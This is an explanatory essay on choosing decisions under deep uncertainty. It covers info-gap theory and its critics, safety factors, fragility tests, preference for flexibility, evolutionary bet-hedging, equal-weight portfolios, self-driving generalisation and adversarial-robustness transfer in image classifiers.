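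In 2019 Vanessa Kosoy proved a regret bound for an agent in environments with traps, assuming the agent has an expert mentor and a finite set of models that includes the true one. More recently Benjamin Plaut, Hanlin Zhu and Stuart Russell studied a learner that tries to maximise its chance of never causing a catastrophe and can apply what the mentor teaches it to similar cases. They showed that in general such a learner must either keep asking for help at a steady rate or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy comes from a class that is learnable when mistakes are harmless, both the rate of asking and the shortfall from the mentor can shrink towards zero. In all this work, the learner relies on the mentor for knowledge of traps that it could not safely gain alone.

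### Can performance choose the rule?

Jesse Clifton and Anthony DiGiovanni argue in *Winning isn't enough* that asking which decision rule wins gives very little guidance for settling disputes between rules. They consider four things that winning could mean.

It could mean never choosing an option that is certain to be worse than another. In the town's original table, none of the three plans is worse than another in every kind of year, so this standard permits all of them. It could also mean doing well in the long run, as Hedge does. That requires repeated attempts and visible results, but Clifton and DiGiovanni are mainly concerned with decisions about the far future, where a mistake may be permanent and nobody sees the final outcome.

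Winning could mean having done well in the past. A track record is evidence only if the causes of past success are still at work, and we need separate support for believing that they are. Finally, a rule might count as winning if it recommends what already seems right. Clifton and DiGiovanni reply that if we judge actions by their consequences, a rule's agreement with our intuitions doesn't in itself count in its favour. They conclude that we also need principles, such as Occam's razor, that we accept for reasons other than performance. Clifton and DiGiovanni favour suspending judgment where those principles don't settle a question.

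The best reply, which draws on Sterkenburg and Grünwald's point about models, is that we can't choose a rule by its performance without assuming something about the world, but the assumption can be modest and specific to the problem. A waterworks that knows how its pumps wear out can compare maintenance rules on that basis without deciding whether the universe is simple. We can also rule out some rules without any such assumption. For example, we can reject following the leader because it lacks Hedge's guarantee against every sequence of events.

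This answers Clifton and DiGiovanni when people understand the mechanism or can try many times. It doesn't help much with the two doors, where the agent chooses once and has no reason to think the good room is more likely to be behind one door than the other.

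## Can robustness be measured without describing the situations?

An engineer can calculate how large an error a design will tolerate without knowing what might cause that error. The small-gain theorem makes this possible for feedback loops, and several measures extend the idea to decisions in general. Analysts using these measures take a plan and an estimate of its results, then examine how the results change if the estimate is wrong. For example, a project that runs 30% over its estimate costs the same whether the cause is a strike, a war or something nobody has thought of.

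### The largest error a plan can survive

The best-known measure of this kind comes from Ben-Haim's info-gap decision theory. The planner specifies a result she must achieve, such as staying within a budget, and prefers the plan whose estimates can be furthest wrong before it misses that result. Ben-Haim, in *When is Non-Probabilistic Robustness a Good Probabilistic Bet?* (2011), defines the robustness of a decision r as

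$$\hat h(r, G_c) = \max\Big\{h : \max_{q \in Q(h)} G(r,q) \le G_c\Big\}$$

G is the loss, G_c is the largest acceptable loss, and q is the quantity the planner is unsure about. Q(h) is the set of all values of q within distance h of her estimate. Since h has no upper limit, she doesn't have to decide how large the error in her estimate could be.

Suppose design A has an estimated cost of 100, which rises to 100(1 + a) if the estimates are off by a fraction a. Design B has an estimated cost of 110 but is half as sensitive, so the same error raises its cost to 110(1 + a/2). The table shows the largest error each design can tolerate.

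| Budget | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| 105 | 0.05 | fails even without an error |
| 112 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| 130 | 0.30 | 0.36 |

A is more robust if the budget is below about 122, and B is more robust if it is higher, so the ranking depends on what the planner needs. Either design can tolerate more error with a larger budget, and no error if the budget equals its estimated cost. Ben-Haim concludes that planners should aim for a result that is good enough, because a plan that must achieve the best result its model predicts will fail if the model is even slightly too optimistic.

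### A worst case around a poor estimate

The operations researcher Moshe Sniedovich has criticised info-gap theory since 2006. In *A bird's view of info-gap decision theory* (2010), he argues that the theory's robustness measure is a simple case of Wald's maximin. We can see this by letting the planner choose an error size h along with the design. She scores h if the design stays within budget for every error up to h, and zero otherwise. Maximin then selects the design that is most robust by info-gap theory's measure.

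Ben-Haim accepts that an analyst can always represent one method as the other, but he points out that the two methods need different information. Suppose the planner believes that the error could be as large as 0.3. The highest possible costs are then 130 for A and 126.5 for B, so a planner who minimises the worst cost picks B. If she instead starts from a budget of 112, A stays within it for errors of up to 0.12 and B only up to 0.04, so a planner who uses info-gap theory picks A. People often know what they can afford better than they know how wrong their estimates might be, which is a good reason to start from the budget.

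Sniedovich's other, more serious objection is that the info-gap measure is local. He identifies it with the radius of stability, the size of the smallest disturbance that makes a system fail. *Risk Analysis 101*, a summary of his working papers, dates that idea to about 1960, and the reciprocal of Doyle's μ is an example of it. Such a measure depends only on what happens between the estimate and the nearest failure. This suits an aircraft whose engineers have a good model. But info-gap theory is meant for severe uncertainty, where the estimate may be far from the truth, and Sniedovich (2012), in *Fooled by Local Robustness*, calls using it there incautious.

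Suppose the town has a forecast of demand for water and two plans for meeting it. The first copes with any demand up to 30% above the forecast and fails beyond that. The second fails if demand is between 20% and 25% above the forecast, but at 25% a neighbouring region has to open a pipeline, after which the town can cope even if demand triples. The info-gap measure gives the first plan 30% and the second 20%. That ranking is right if the forecast is fairly reliable, but if demand could easily double, the second plan is much safer. The scores don't reflect this because they depend only on the smallest increase in demand at which each plan fails.

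Ben-Haim replies that info-gap theory measures how much error a plan can tolerate, which is useful when nobody can say how large the error will be. The planner then judges whether that tolerance is large enough for her to be confident over a wide range or only close to her models. But to judge whether 30% is large, she needs some idea of how wrong demand forecasts tend to be, which is much of the knowledge the method was supposed to do without. The reply also doesn't address the second plan, which scores low despite coping with almost every error.

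Comparing different kinds of error requires knowing something about how easily each could occur. Suppose the reservoir is acceptable until rainfall is 20% below the estimate, and desalination is acceptable until electricity costs 60% more than expected. Desalination tolerates the larger percentage error, but electricity prices can double within a year, while a 20% fall in average rainfall would be a drastic change of climate. The planner needs to judge how easily each error could occur in order to choose a common unit for the two.

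### When tolerance is also a good bet

Ben-Haim has proved theorems on when the more robust choice is also the more likely to succeed. The simplest applies when there is a single uncertain number, a higher value always makes things worse (or always better), and the decision affects neither the number's probabilities nor the sets Q(h).

The two designs meet these conditions if the same error a applies to both. With a budget of 130, A succeeds if a is at most 0.30, and B succeeds if a is at most 0.36. B therefore succeeds whenever A does, and sometimes when A doesn't, so the planner can know that B is at least as likely to succeed without knowing any of the probabilities.

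Ben-Haim also applies the theorem to a foraging animal. Suppose that by nightfall it can collect exactly 100 calories where it is, or an estimated 110 at a site it knows less well. If it needs 90 calories to survive the night, it should stay, because success is certain. If it needs 105, staying is certain to fail, so it should leave, however unreliable the estimate. An animal that always chose the site with the higher expected intake would leave in both cases and would sometimes starve unnecessarily.

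The result is less useful if each design has its own error. Suppose A uses ordinary pipes and B uses a new kind of membrane. B can tolerate an error of 0.36 and A only 0.30, but estimates for new technology are often less accurate. If B's error exceeds 0.36 one time in five, and A's exceeds 0.30 one time in twenty, A is the safer choice despite its lower robustness.

Ben-Haim's more general theorem covers such cases. It requires the sets Q(h) to be "coherent" with the true probabilities, which he describes as an overlap of information between them. But his definition of coherence has two parts. For a loss that rises with the uncertain number, the first part holds when one decision is more likely to succeed than the other, and the second, under the theorem's other assumptions, holds when that same decision is more robust. The theorem therefore assumes that the two rankings agree, which is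 also its conclusion.

Ben-Haim argues that competition can favour coherent sets even when planners don't know the probabilities. Animals and firms whose sets happen to be coherent survive more often, so coherent sets spread even if nobody understands why they work. This is plausible for foraging, which animals do every day. But it gives no reason to expect coherent sets from a town that builds one water system in fifty years, or from anyone facing conditions unlike those in which the survivors competed.

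### Safety factors

Engineers were measuring tolerance to error long before info-gap theory. A safety factor is the load at which a structure would fail divided by the load the designers expect. Ben-Haim (2005), in *Info-gap Decision Theory For Engineering Design*, works out the robustness of a tapered beam fixed to a wall at one end, which comes very close to this:

$$\hat\alpha = \frac{4 w \theta^2 \sigma_c}{3L^4} - \tilde\varphi$$

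Here L is the beam's length, w its width, θ the area of its side profile, σ_c the highest stress allowed and φ̃ the expected load per metre. The first term is the evenly spread load at which the stress reaches its limit. If that load is 1,500 newtons per metre and the expected load is 1,000, the robustness is 500 and the safety factor is 1.5. The lightest beam that can carry the expected load has a robustness of zero. Because the first term is proportional to θ², 22% more material than this beam gives a safety factor of 1.5, and 41% more gives 2.

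The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has defended safety factors as protection against failures that nobody has identified and that a probability calculation would therefore leave out. The beam's extra strength, for example, helps if the crowd is heavier than expected, the steel is weaker or the designer made an arithmetical mistake. It also helps against a cause nobody thought of, provided that cause adds load or removes strength.

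That condition limits the protection. A reservoir with 50% more capacity than the town expects to need will help with a leak, a dry spring or a new crop that needs a lot of water, but not with a chemical spill that makes all the water undrinkable. A safety factor also doesn't measure how likely failure is. A factor of 1.2 may be ample for a steady load, while a factor of 2 may be too small for a load that often doubles.

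### Harm that accelerates

Instead of asking how much stress a plan can take, we can ask whether each further increase in stress does more harm than the last. Taleb and Douady (2012), in *Mathematical Definition, Mapping, and Detection of (Anti)Fragility*, build a definition of fragility around this. Let x be an outcome with probability density f, Ω its central value and K a lower value at which serious damage begins. They compare two integrals:

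$$s = \int_{-\infty}^{\Omega} (\Omega - x) f(x)\,dx, \qquad \xi = \int_{-\infty}^{K} (\Omega - x) f(x)\,dx$$

The quantity s measures how far outcomes tend to fall below the centre, while ξ counts only the outcomes below a threshold K. Fragility is the rate at which ξ grows as s grows. An object is fragile if a slightly more variable world causes it much more serious damage.

Few people know f well enough to calculate this. But Taleb and Douady prove that, under certain conditions, a result is more fragile than the stress it depends on if the harm accelerates as the stress grows. This leads to a test that needs only three calculations. Take a level of stress x, move it up and down by the same amount Δ, and compute

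$$H = \frac{f(x+\Delta) + f(x-\Delta)}{2} - f(x)$$

where f is now the result at each level of stress. A negative H means that the extra stress does more harm than the relief does good.

In their example, a government expects 9% unemployment and a deficit of 200 billion. At 8% the deficit would be 75 billion, and at 10% it would be 550 billion. The average of the two is 312.5 billion, so H is −112.5 billion. If unemployment is as likely to be one point above the forecast as one point below it, the government's deficit forecast is far too optimistic even though its unemployment forecast is right on average.

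The test can be useful even when the model is wrong. Taleb and Douady compare it to measuring a child with a faulty ruler, which gives the wrong height but still shows whether the child is growing. *A New Heuristic Measure of Fragility and Tail Risks* (Taleb, Canetti and colleagues, IMF, 2012) states the conditions for this, one of which is that the model's error doesn't change direction. The paper applies the test to simulated crises at 12 large American banks. One bank lost 15 percentage points of its capital ratio, the second-largest loss, but ranked only tenth for fragility when several conditions worsened together. Another lost less than 3 points, so an ordinary stress test would not have flagged it, but it ranked fourth for fragility. The rankings come from the model that produced the simulated crises, so they don't show which banks would really have failed.

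To apply the test to the town, suppose a dry year has 150 millimetres less rain than a normal one, and a severe drought has 300 millimetres less. With the dry year in the middle, H is −20 for the reservoir, −7 for the mixed plan and −0.5 for desalination, so the reservoir is the most fragile, as we would expect. But a fourth plan with payoffs of 100, 60 and 20 has an H of zero and passes the test, even though it matches the reservoir in a normal year and a severe drought and does worse in a dry year.

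Taleb and Douady argue that people notice and correct steady losses early, because small stresses are common. If harm were proportional to stress, the accumulated small knocks would already have broken a coffee cup. This argument works for coffee cups but may not work where stresses are rare, such as in a town that goes decades without a dry year.

The result also depends on how the planner measures the stress. Suppose earthquakes of magnitude 5, 6 and 7 cause damage of 1, 10 and 50. The damage accelerates, rising by 9 and then by 40, so the buildings are fragile when stress is measured by magnitude. But each step in magnitude releases about 32 times as much energy, so the damage per unit of extra energy falls, and the buildings are not fragile when stress is measured by energy.

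Most importantly, someone has to choose which stress to vary. Desalination hardly depends on rainfall, but it might do very badly if the price of electricity tripled, and only a planner who thought of varying the price would find out. Taleb and Douady acknowledge that their test cannot detect errors caused by leaving out an important variable. It can detect that a planner has wrongly treated a variable as fixed, which is a common mistake and much easier to find.

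### Keeping options open

A plan may also cope with surprises because the planner can change it. Shachter and Mandelbaum's mid-1990s paper *A Measure of Decision Flexibility* distinguishes robust flexibility from adaptive flexibility. A factory whose costs vary little with output has robust flexibility, while an investment that its owner can sell when the market changes has adaptive flexibility.

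To compare plans on both, they exaggerate the uncertainty in the planner's model to stand in for the uncertainty she left out. Their formula is the one Hansen and Sargent use for fear of misspecification, with λ = 1/(kr), where r is the planner's risk aversion and k is the degree of exaggeration.

One plan is more flexible than another if its value is at least as high for every k above some level. This definition makes desalination the most flexible of the town's three plans, although a finished desalination plant is hard to convert to another use.

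This happens because a larger k means a smaller λ, which brings the rule closer to maximin. With finitely many outcomes, the plan with the higher worst payoff is always the more flexible one. The measure therefore depends on the list of situations, as maximin does. Shachter and Mandelbaum admit that their assumptions are hard to justify, including that unmodelled uncertainty lies where the modelled uncertainty does. They think the measure may be most valuable for prompting people to invent better plans.

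Economists have used flexibility differently, to infer what a person thinks might happen. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied choices between sets of options from which a person will later pick one. Suppose someone has to choose a menu today for a dinner several months away. If she knew what she would want, a menu with fish and steak would be worth no more to her than the better of the two dishes alone. If she strictly prefers the longer menu to either dish alone, she must be unsure of her future taste. Kreps showed that a person whose preferences satisfy fairly weak conditions chooses as though she valued each menu x at

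$$V(x) = \sum_{s} \max_{b \in x} U(b,s)$$

where b is a dish and each s is a possible future taste. These tastes play the role of situations, but nobody has to list them in advance, because the economist derives them from the person's choices.

Different sets of tastes can fit the same choices. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) gives the example of a person who always prefers a longer menu to a shorter one. With three dishes, her choices of menu fit both a set of tastes in which two of the dishes always tie and another in which no two ever do. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini solve this by adding menus that contain lotteries, such as a coin toss between two dishes. Only one set of tastes then fits, provided her future tastes follow the usual rules for comparing lotteries.

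Of these measures, this one comes closest to representing a possibility without describing it. Suppose the reservoir is the best plan in every column of the council's table, but the council still pays to keep a coastal site where it could build a desalination plant. Judged by the table alone, the payment is a waste. On Kreps's approach, it shows that the council allows for some future in which it would want the site, even if no councillor can describe that future. Dekel and colleagues take no position on whether someone who chooses this way really foresees such futures or only acts as if she did.

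The inference goes from choices to beliefs, so it can't tell the council how much the site is worth. If the council had sold the site, an economist would have found no sign of a missing possibility, although a spill would have been just as likely. Choices between menus may not even reveal how the person deals with her uncertainty. Gorno and Natenzon show in *Subjective ambiguity and preference for flexibility* that if someone never prefers a menu to a larger one that contains it, her choices also fit extreme pessimism about her own future tastes. Ahn and Sarver's *Preference for flexibility and random choice* adds data on what people later pick from their menus, and works out when the tastes inferred from those picks match the tastes inferred from the choice of menu. They may well not match for a person who meets something truly unforeseen.

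The number of options is also a poor guide to how much they will help. Three possible dam sites on the same river give the council more choices than one site on the coast, but none of the three would help if a spill contaminated the river.

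## Do diversity and simple rules protect against surprises?

Lehman and colleagues argue that machine learning researchers could learn from evolution how to deal with surprises. Their example is the zebra mussel, which travelled from Europe to the Great Lakes in ships' ballast tanks in the late 1980s. The mussels spread quickly, displaced native species and clogged water intake pipes. Natural selection had produced them without a list of situations, a set of probabilities or a measure of tolerance.

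### What reinforcement learning leaves out

Their main target is reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. In the standard model, the agent observes its situation at each step, acts, receives a reward and moves to a new situation, under rules that never change. The usual aim is to maximise the expected value of

$$G = R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots$$

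Each R is the reward at one step, and γ is a discount factor below 1. If γ is 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its value, and one 1,000 steps away for about 0.004%. A disaster that far ahead has almost no effect on what the agent learns.

Lehman and colleagues also criticise most methods for assuming that the agent will work in the same fixed environment it trained in. These methods also divide experience into episodes, so a robot can wear out its motors to finish a task faster without doing worse in the next episode. And they score one agent at a time, although a company may put the same policy into thousands of cars. Suppose each of 1,000 cars fails on 1% of days. If the failures are independent, about ten cars fail on a typical day. If a rare kind of weather causes all the failures, all 1,000 cars fail together on about one day in 100. A car's expected reward can be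 the same in both cases.

Some researchers relax these assumptions with meta-learning, which trains an agent on many tasks so that it can learn new ones quickly. But the new tasks usually come from the same distribution as the old ones, so an ideal agent only has to recognise which kind of task it faces and apply a solution it already knows.

Lehman and colleagues call the general approach "anticipate-and-train": designers collect or imagine as many situations as they can, train a single policy on them and release it. Training harder on those situations may even make the agent more brittle in others, much as firebreaks placed for the expected sparks left the model forest exposed to different ones.

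### Diversify and filter

Evolution, markets and science mostly work by what Lehman and colleagues call "diversify-and-filter". They keep producing different approaches, and later events eliminate the ones that fail. In evolution, the paper credits four mechanisms:

- Persistence as a filter: a lineage that dies out takes its way of life with it, and no discount factor limits how far in the future that failure can come.
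- Continual diversification: lineages keep branching, so many ways of life exist at once.
- New situations from other organisms: when one species adapts, the conditions for its neighbours change.
- An open-ended search space: mutations can alter almost anything about an organism, including how it learns.

Lehman and colleagues do not recommend ordinary evolutionary algorithms, most of which look for the best solution to a fixed problem and soon produce a uniform population. One of their suggestions is to train many different policies that all do well in ordinary conditions, then discard those that fail on unusual test cases. But people or language models would have to supply the test cases, so this would remove only policies that fail in anticipated situations.

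### What survival proves

The zebra mussel is a selected example, because species that reached the lakes and died there didn't clog pipes and so drew little attention. Most species that have ever lived are extinct. If 1,024 lineages each have a 50% chance of surviving any catastrophe, purely by luck, about one will be left after ten catastrophes. That lineage will have survived every catastrophe so far, but its chance of surviving the next one will still be 50%.

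A record of survival is better evidence of future survival if lineages differ in how likely they are to survive. Suppose half of them survive each catastrophe with probability 90% and the rest with probability 50%. After ten catastrophes, about 99.7% of the survivors will be of the hardier kind, so a typical survivor has a 90% chance of surviving the next one. Lehman and colleagues appeal to a similar idea, the Lindy effect, which holds that an adaptable solution that has lasted a long time is more likely to keep lasting than an untested one.

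This works only if surviving the next catastrophe takes the same qualities as surviving the earlier ones. Trilobites flourished for over 200 million years before they died out. Lehman and colleagues attribute their extinction partly to competition and predation from better-adapted species such as early jawed fish, and accept that surviving for a long time never proves that a way of life is safe.

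A population can also be robust when its members are not. Lehman and colleagues think evolution on Earth would probably survive a full-scale nuclear war, but most individual organisms would not. Filtering by failure is also a poor way to choose a car's software if the failures are fatal crashes. Their best answer to these objections is that the filter has left individuals with useful traits, such as mice's fear of open spaces and people's ability to drive in a foreign country without retraining. This is a fair reply, but the process that produced those traits killed enormous numbers of earlier animals.

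### Hedging with seeds

Natural selection doesn't always favour robustness. Gluck and colleagues imagine a bird that can lay one egg or two, with a predator nearby half the time. Two chicks make more noise than one, so the predator is more likely to find them. Laying one egg produces an average of 0.9 surviving offspring with a predator nearby and 1 without, while laying two produces 0.2 and 2. The overall average is 0.95 for one egg and 1.1 for two, so selection favours two eggs even though few chicks survive when a predator is near. Each nest faces a separate risk, so the losses average out across a large population.

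The result is different when a bad year affects everyone at once. Gluck and colleagues also describe an annual plant whose seeds either germinate in spring or stay dormant for another year. Suppose a seed that germinates leaves five new seeds in a good year and none in a bad one, dormant seeds always survive, and four years in five are good. If a share g of the seeds germinates each year, the number of seeds grows in the long run by a yearly factor of

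$$(1+4g)^{0.8}\,(1-g)^{0.2}$$

| Share germinating | Factor in a good year | Factor in a bad year | Average factor | Long-run factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 75% | 4 | 0.25 | 3.25 | 2.30 |
| 50% | 3 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.10 |
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If every seed germinates, the average number of descendants per seed after ten years is about a million. That average comes entirely from the 11% chance of ten good years in a row, which would leave almost ten million. Otherwise, the plant dies out. Germinating 75% of the seeds gives a lower average but the highest long-run growth. Over ten years, two of them bad, it leaves 4,096 descendants per seed.

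Some plants leave some of their seeds dormant in the soil, a strategy biologists call bet-hedging. If a bad year kills all the seedlings, the dormant seeds keep the plant's lineage alive. This works whether the seedlings die from drought, frost or an insect new to the plant, but it doesn't help against a new fungus that destroys seeds in the soil.

The best share of seeds to germinate also depends on how often bad years come. If they become as common as good ones, a plant that still germinates 75% of its seeds will see its numbers neither grow nor shrink in the long run. If it germinated 37.5% instead, its numbers would grow by an average of 25% a year.

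Selection adjusts such strategies to the recent past. Gluck and colleagues give the example of El Niño, a warming of the Pacific that affects weather worldwide about every five years. Just after one, a population is better adapted to another El Niño, although the next year will probably be normal. In long calm periods, robust types become rarer. A robust type that leaves 2% fewer offspring per generation than the rest of the population would fall from half the population to less than 2% after 200 calm generations.

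### Lessons for machines

Dietterich (2017), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence*, draws five lessons from biology: evolution is not optimisation, organisms compete against adversaries, populations contain diverse individuals, individuals have redundant parts (such as alternative metabolic pathways), and organisms can disperse to healthier environments. He explains the first by saying "You can't overfit if you don't optimize". The El Niño example suggests that this is too optimistic, because selection can fit a population too closely to recent conditions even though nobody is optimising.

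Diversity is more promising. Dietterich suggests using a portfolio of models to deal with phenomena that a single model leaves out. IBM's question-answering system Watson, for example, combined more than 100 techniques. The benefit depends on the models failing for different reasons. If three models each fail independently in 10% of cases, all three fail in only 0.1%. But if they learned from the same incomplete data, they may all fail in the same 10%.

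The same applies to the town. If it had both a reservoir and a desalination plant, it would still have some drinking water after a chemical spill in the reservoir, even if no councillor had anticipated one. But it would lose both supplies if they shared a treatment works and the spill contaminated the works.

### Cars in unfamiliar countries

In January 2025, Lehman and colleagues wrote that sending a driving policy trained only in the United States to Britain seemed "exceedingly ambitious". The closest test since then went in the opposite direction. EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI* gives figures from Wayve, a British self-driving software company whose model did worse when it first drove in the United States without any American training. Performance improved fivefold after 100 hours of American data and 40-fold after another 400 hours. According to Autonomous Vehicle International,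 it was then close to its British level.

Wayve has since tried its software in many more places. Its *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025) describes taking one model to 90 cities on three continents without retraining it. Wayve had no earlier data from 14% of them. People supervised the driving, and Wayve does not report how often they had to intervene. A 2026 statement published by Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, an investor in Wayve, puts the total at more than 500 cities.

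Driverless taxis already run in many American cities. In September 2026 Waymo opened a service in Las Vegas, its fourth new American city that month, but it did not yet have a permit for London (Popa, *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas*, 2026). London's first robotaxi service uses Wayve's software in Uber cars, and by law it must have a person in the driver's seat (Popa, *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, 2026). Wayve collects training data in London, so this service doesn't test its software in an unfamiliar country.

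The example from 2025 quickly became dated, and Lehman and colleagues warned that the failures of current models keep changing. But Wayve's progress came largely from anticipate-and-train on a larger scale, since its model learned from data covering more than 70 countries. The results show that broad training helps with unfamiliar cities, though they are much weaker evidence that it helps with an event that is new in every country.

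### Can selection produce general solutions?

Frank (2026), in *Generalization as the great leap in evolvability*, suggests that evolution benefits from a similar effect. An animal might recognise only the exact outline of a rattlesnake, or it might recognise snakes in general, including species its ancestors never met. Frank asks what makes the general solution more likely.

As a system is given more adjustable parameters, its error on new cases tends to rise as their number approaches the number needed to fit the data exactly. Beyond that point the error often falls again, a pattern known as double descent. Statisticians used to expect a system with too many parameters to memorise its data and do badly on new cases. But a very large system can fit the same data in many ways, and training tends to find simple ones.

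Frank treats the regulatory connections between genes as parameters and past environments as training data. He predicts that yeast should generalise better than bacteria, multicellular organisms better than single cells, and old genetic circuits better than recent ones.

These are predictions, and he presents no new data to test them. Much of the theory comes from networks that learn by gradient methods, which adjust all their parameters in the direction that reduces error. Selection works on random mutations instead. His argument that simple solutions take up more of the parameter space, and are therefore easier to find, could apply to both. If he is right, organisms owe some of their robustness to the kind of generalisation that Lehman and colleagues consider insufficient in neural networks.

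Lehman and colleagues illustrate their doubt with an unfamiliar mushroom that looks like a mixture of several edible ones. Generalising from known mushrooms suggests that it is safe, but it is wiser not to eat it.

### Equal shares against optimisation

A rule that ignores most of the available data can sometimes do better than one that uses it all. In about the fourth century, Rabbi Issac bar Aha advised people to keep a third of their wealth in land, a third in merchandise and a third readily available. The general rule is to divide wealth equally among N assets. In 1952 the economist Harry Markowitz showed how to calculate the best mix from the assets' average returns, how much those returns vary and how closely they move together.

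DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, compared dividing money equally among assets with 14 optimising models on seven datasets. They used past returns to set each model's portfolio, then measured its performance in later months. No model was consistently better than equal shares on return relative to risk, the certain return an investor would accept instead of the portfolio, or the amount of trading.

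An example in an earlier draft, *1/N* (2006), shows how optimisation goes wrong. Two assets both have a true average return of 8% a year and a volatility of 20%, and their returns have a correlation ρ of 0.99. For two assets with equal volatility and estimated returns m₁ and m₂, the model's share for the first asset is

$$\frac{m_1 - \rho\, m_2}{(1-\rho)(m_1 + m_2)}$$

With the correct returns, this gives 50%. If the investor mistakenly estimates the first return at 9%, it gives 635%. She must then hold minus 535% of the second asset, which means borrowing and selling it to buy more of the first. Her expected return is still 8%, but her volatility rises from 20% to about 26%.

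Optimising a portfolio of 25 assets requires estimates of 25 average returns, 25 variances and 300 correlations. DeMiguel and colleagues calculated that, with figures typical of American stocks, the basic optimising model would need about 3,000 months of data to beat dividing the money equally among the assets. With 50 assets, it would need more than 6,000 months, or 500 years. Investors typically use five or ten years of data.

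The explanation is a trade-off between two sources of error:

$$\text{expected squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Suppose the true average returns of a group of assets differ from their common mean by about 0.2 percentage points a month, while each asset's return varies by about 5 points from month to month. Treating the assets as identical gives a squared error of 0.2², or 0.04. Estimating each average separately from 120 months of data replaces this error with a variance of 5²/120, or about 0.21. The separate estimates become more accurate only after 625 months.

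### When optimisation wins

In the draft's simulations, optimisation outperforms equal shares when the data cover a long period, the best possible portfolio is much better than equal shares, and there are few assets. *Mitigating estimation risk in asset allocation* (2016) argues for a compromise, in which the investor uses limited information such as each asset's volatility and ignores how the assets move together.

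Gelmini and Uberti (2024) repeated the comparison in *The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark*, using data up to 2023 that included the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic. More strategies beat equal shares than in the original study, but none did so systematically. The return relative to risk of Markowitz's basic method was more than twice that of equal shares on one dataset of American stocks, but less than a third of it on a dataset of American industries. A strategy in which each asset contributes equally to the risk did significantly better than equal shares on three of the six datasets, though by small margins on two of those three.

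The investment strategies reported as successful may also be a selected sample, as surviving species are. Bowei Li tested 13 strategies that were supposed to beat dividing money equally, using 6,000 datasets sampled from American stocks. None did so consistently, and they won by a statistically significant margin in at most 10% of the datasets.

### Why this is not protection against new events

Equal shares do well in these studies because they avoid errors in estimating ordinary market behaviour, so their success doesn't show that they cope with new kinds of event. Gelmini and Uberti do include two severe shocks in their data, and they attribute the larger number of strategies that beat equal shares to the greater volatility of those years.

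The rule can also do harm in some unfamiliar events. An investor who keeps the shares equal has to buy more of whatever has fallen. Suppose she holds ten assets in equal shares, and one halves in value every month for six months while the others stay the same. She loses 26% of her wealth if she restores equal shares each month, but just under 10% if she leaves the portfolio alone. The studies could easily miss this problem because most of their assets were broad portfolios, such as whole industries or countries, which rarely collapse completely.

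Equal shares also depend on how someone lists the assets, just as the equal-weights rule depends on how a planner divides the columns. If the rabbi's follower counts farmland and pasture as separate assets, land makes up half of his wealth instead of a third.

Simplicity alone doesn't make a rule safe either. Putting everything into the first asset on the list is just as simple and also requires no estimation, but one bad event could ruin the investor. The greater safety of equal shares comes from the assets, since a single event is unlikely to destroy them all.

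Other simple rules rely on similar facts. A toad that avoids large moving things will avoid many predators that its ancestors never met, because predators of toads tend to be large and to move. Refusing to eat unfamiliar mushrooms is wise as long as there is other food, but it could be fatal in a famine that has destroyed all the familiar crops.

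## Does robustness to tested changes carry over to untested ones?

Machine learning researchers can measure how far robustness to some changes carries over to others, because they control what a system is trained on. They train an image classifier to withstand some kinds of change, then count its errors on both those kinds and others left out of training. The researchers already know about the omitted changes, so these tests cover unpredicted situations, meaning ones the classifier was not trained for, but not unpredictable ones.

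### Training against one kind of change

An adversarial example is an image altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel it. The standard defence, adversarial training, creates such images during training and teaches the classifier their correct labels. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, studied whether one classifier can resist both tiny changes to every pixel and large changes to a few.

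They proved that it can't in a simple artificial task. Each item belongs to class +1 or class −1, and the classifier receives one strong clue and 10,000 weak ones. The strong clue is either +1 or −1 and matches the class 95% of the time. Each weak clue is a random number with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of 0.02 in the direction of the class. The sum of the weak clues averages 200 in the direction of the class, with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign gives the correct class about 98% of the time.

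An attacker who shifts every clue by 0.04 reverses the average of the sum of the weak clues but hardly affects the strong clue. An attacker who can make changes totalling 2 can flip the strong clue but can move the sum of the weak clues by only 2. A classifier that relies on the strong clue therefore resists only the first attack, and one that relies on the weak clues resists only the second. The theorem shows that every possible classifier has an error rate of at least 50% when averaged over the two attacks, which is no better than guessing.

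Tramèr and Boneh then trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. An ordinary classifier labelled 95.7% of unaltered photographs correctly, but none under either attack. Training against tiny changes raised accuracy under that attack to 71.0%, but accuracy was only 16.4% when the attacker could pick either kind of change for each photograph. Training on both kinds raised this to 61.1%.

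In this experiment, training against one attack gave a little protection against the other. The theorem and earlier experiments cited in the paper are evidence that it can also do harm. In those earlier experiments, resistance to small pixel changes sometimes made classifiers more vulnerable to rotations and shifts. The paper also reports that familiar changes can combine into a new one. A classifier trained on both pixel changes and rotations was right 65.7% of the time when the attacker had to choose one, but 56.0% when the attacker could blend a weaker version of each.

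### Attacks held back for the test

In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) varied how strongly they trained a classifier against tiny changes to every pixel, then tested it on six other attacks, including simulated fog, snow and warping. On their scale, a score of 100 means the classifier was as accurate against an attack as the best classifier trained directly against that attack.

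| Largest change per pixel in training (out of 255) | Score on the trained attack | Average score on six other attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 4 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Moderate training on one kind of attack helped a good deal against attacks the classifier had never seen. Stronger training improved its score on the trained attack but reduced its score on the others. An engineer who measured only the trained attack would have chosen a classifier from one of the last two rows. Adding a second kind of attack to the training didn't help much. The best classifier trained on one kind of attack scored 50.7 on the six others, and the best trained on two kinds scored 50.9 but required twice as much computation.

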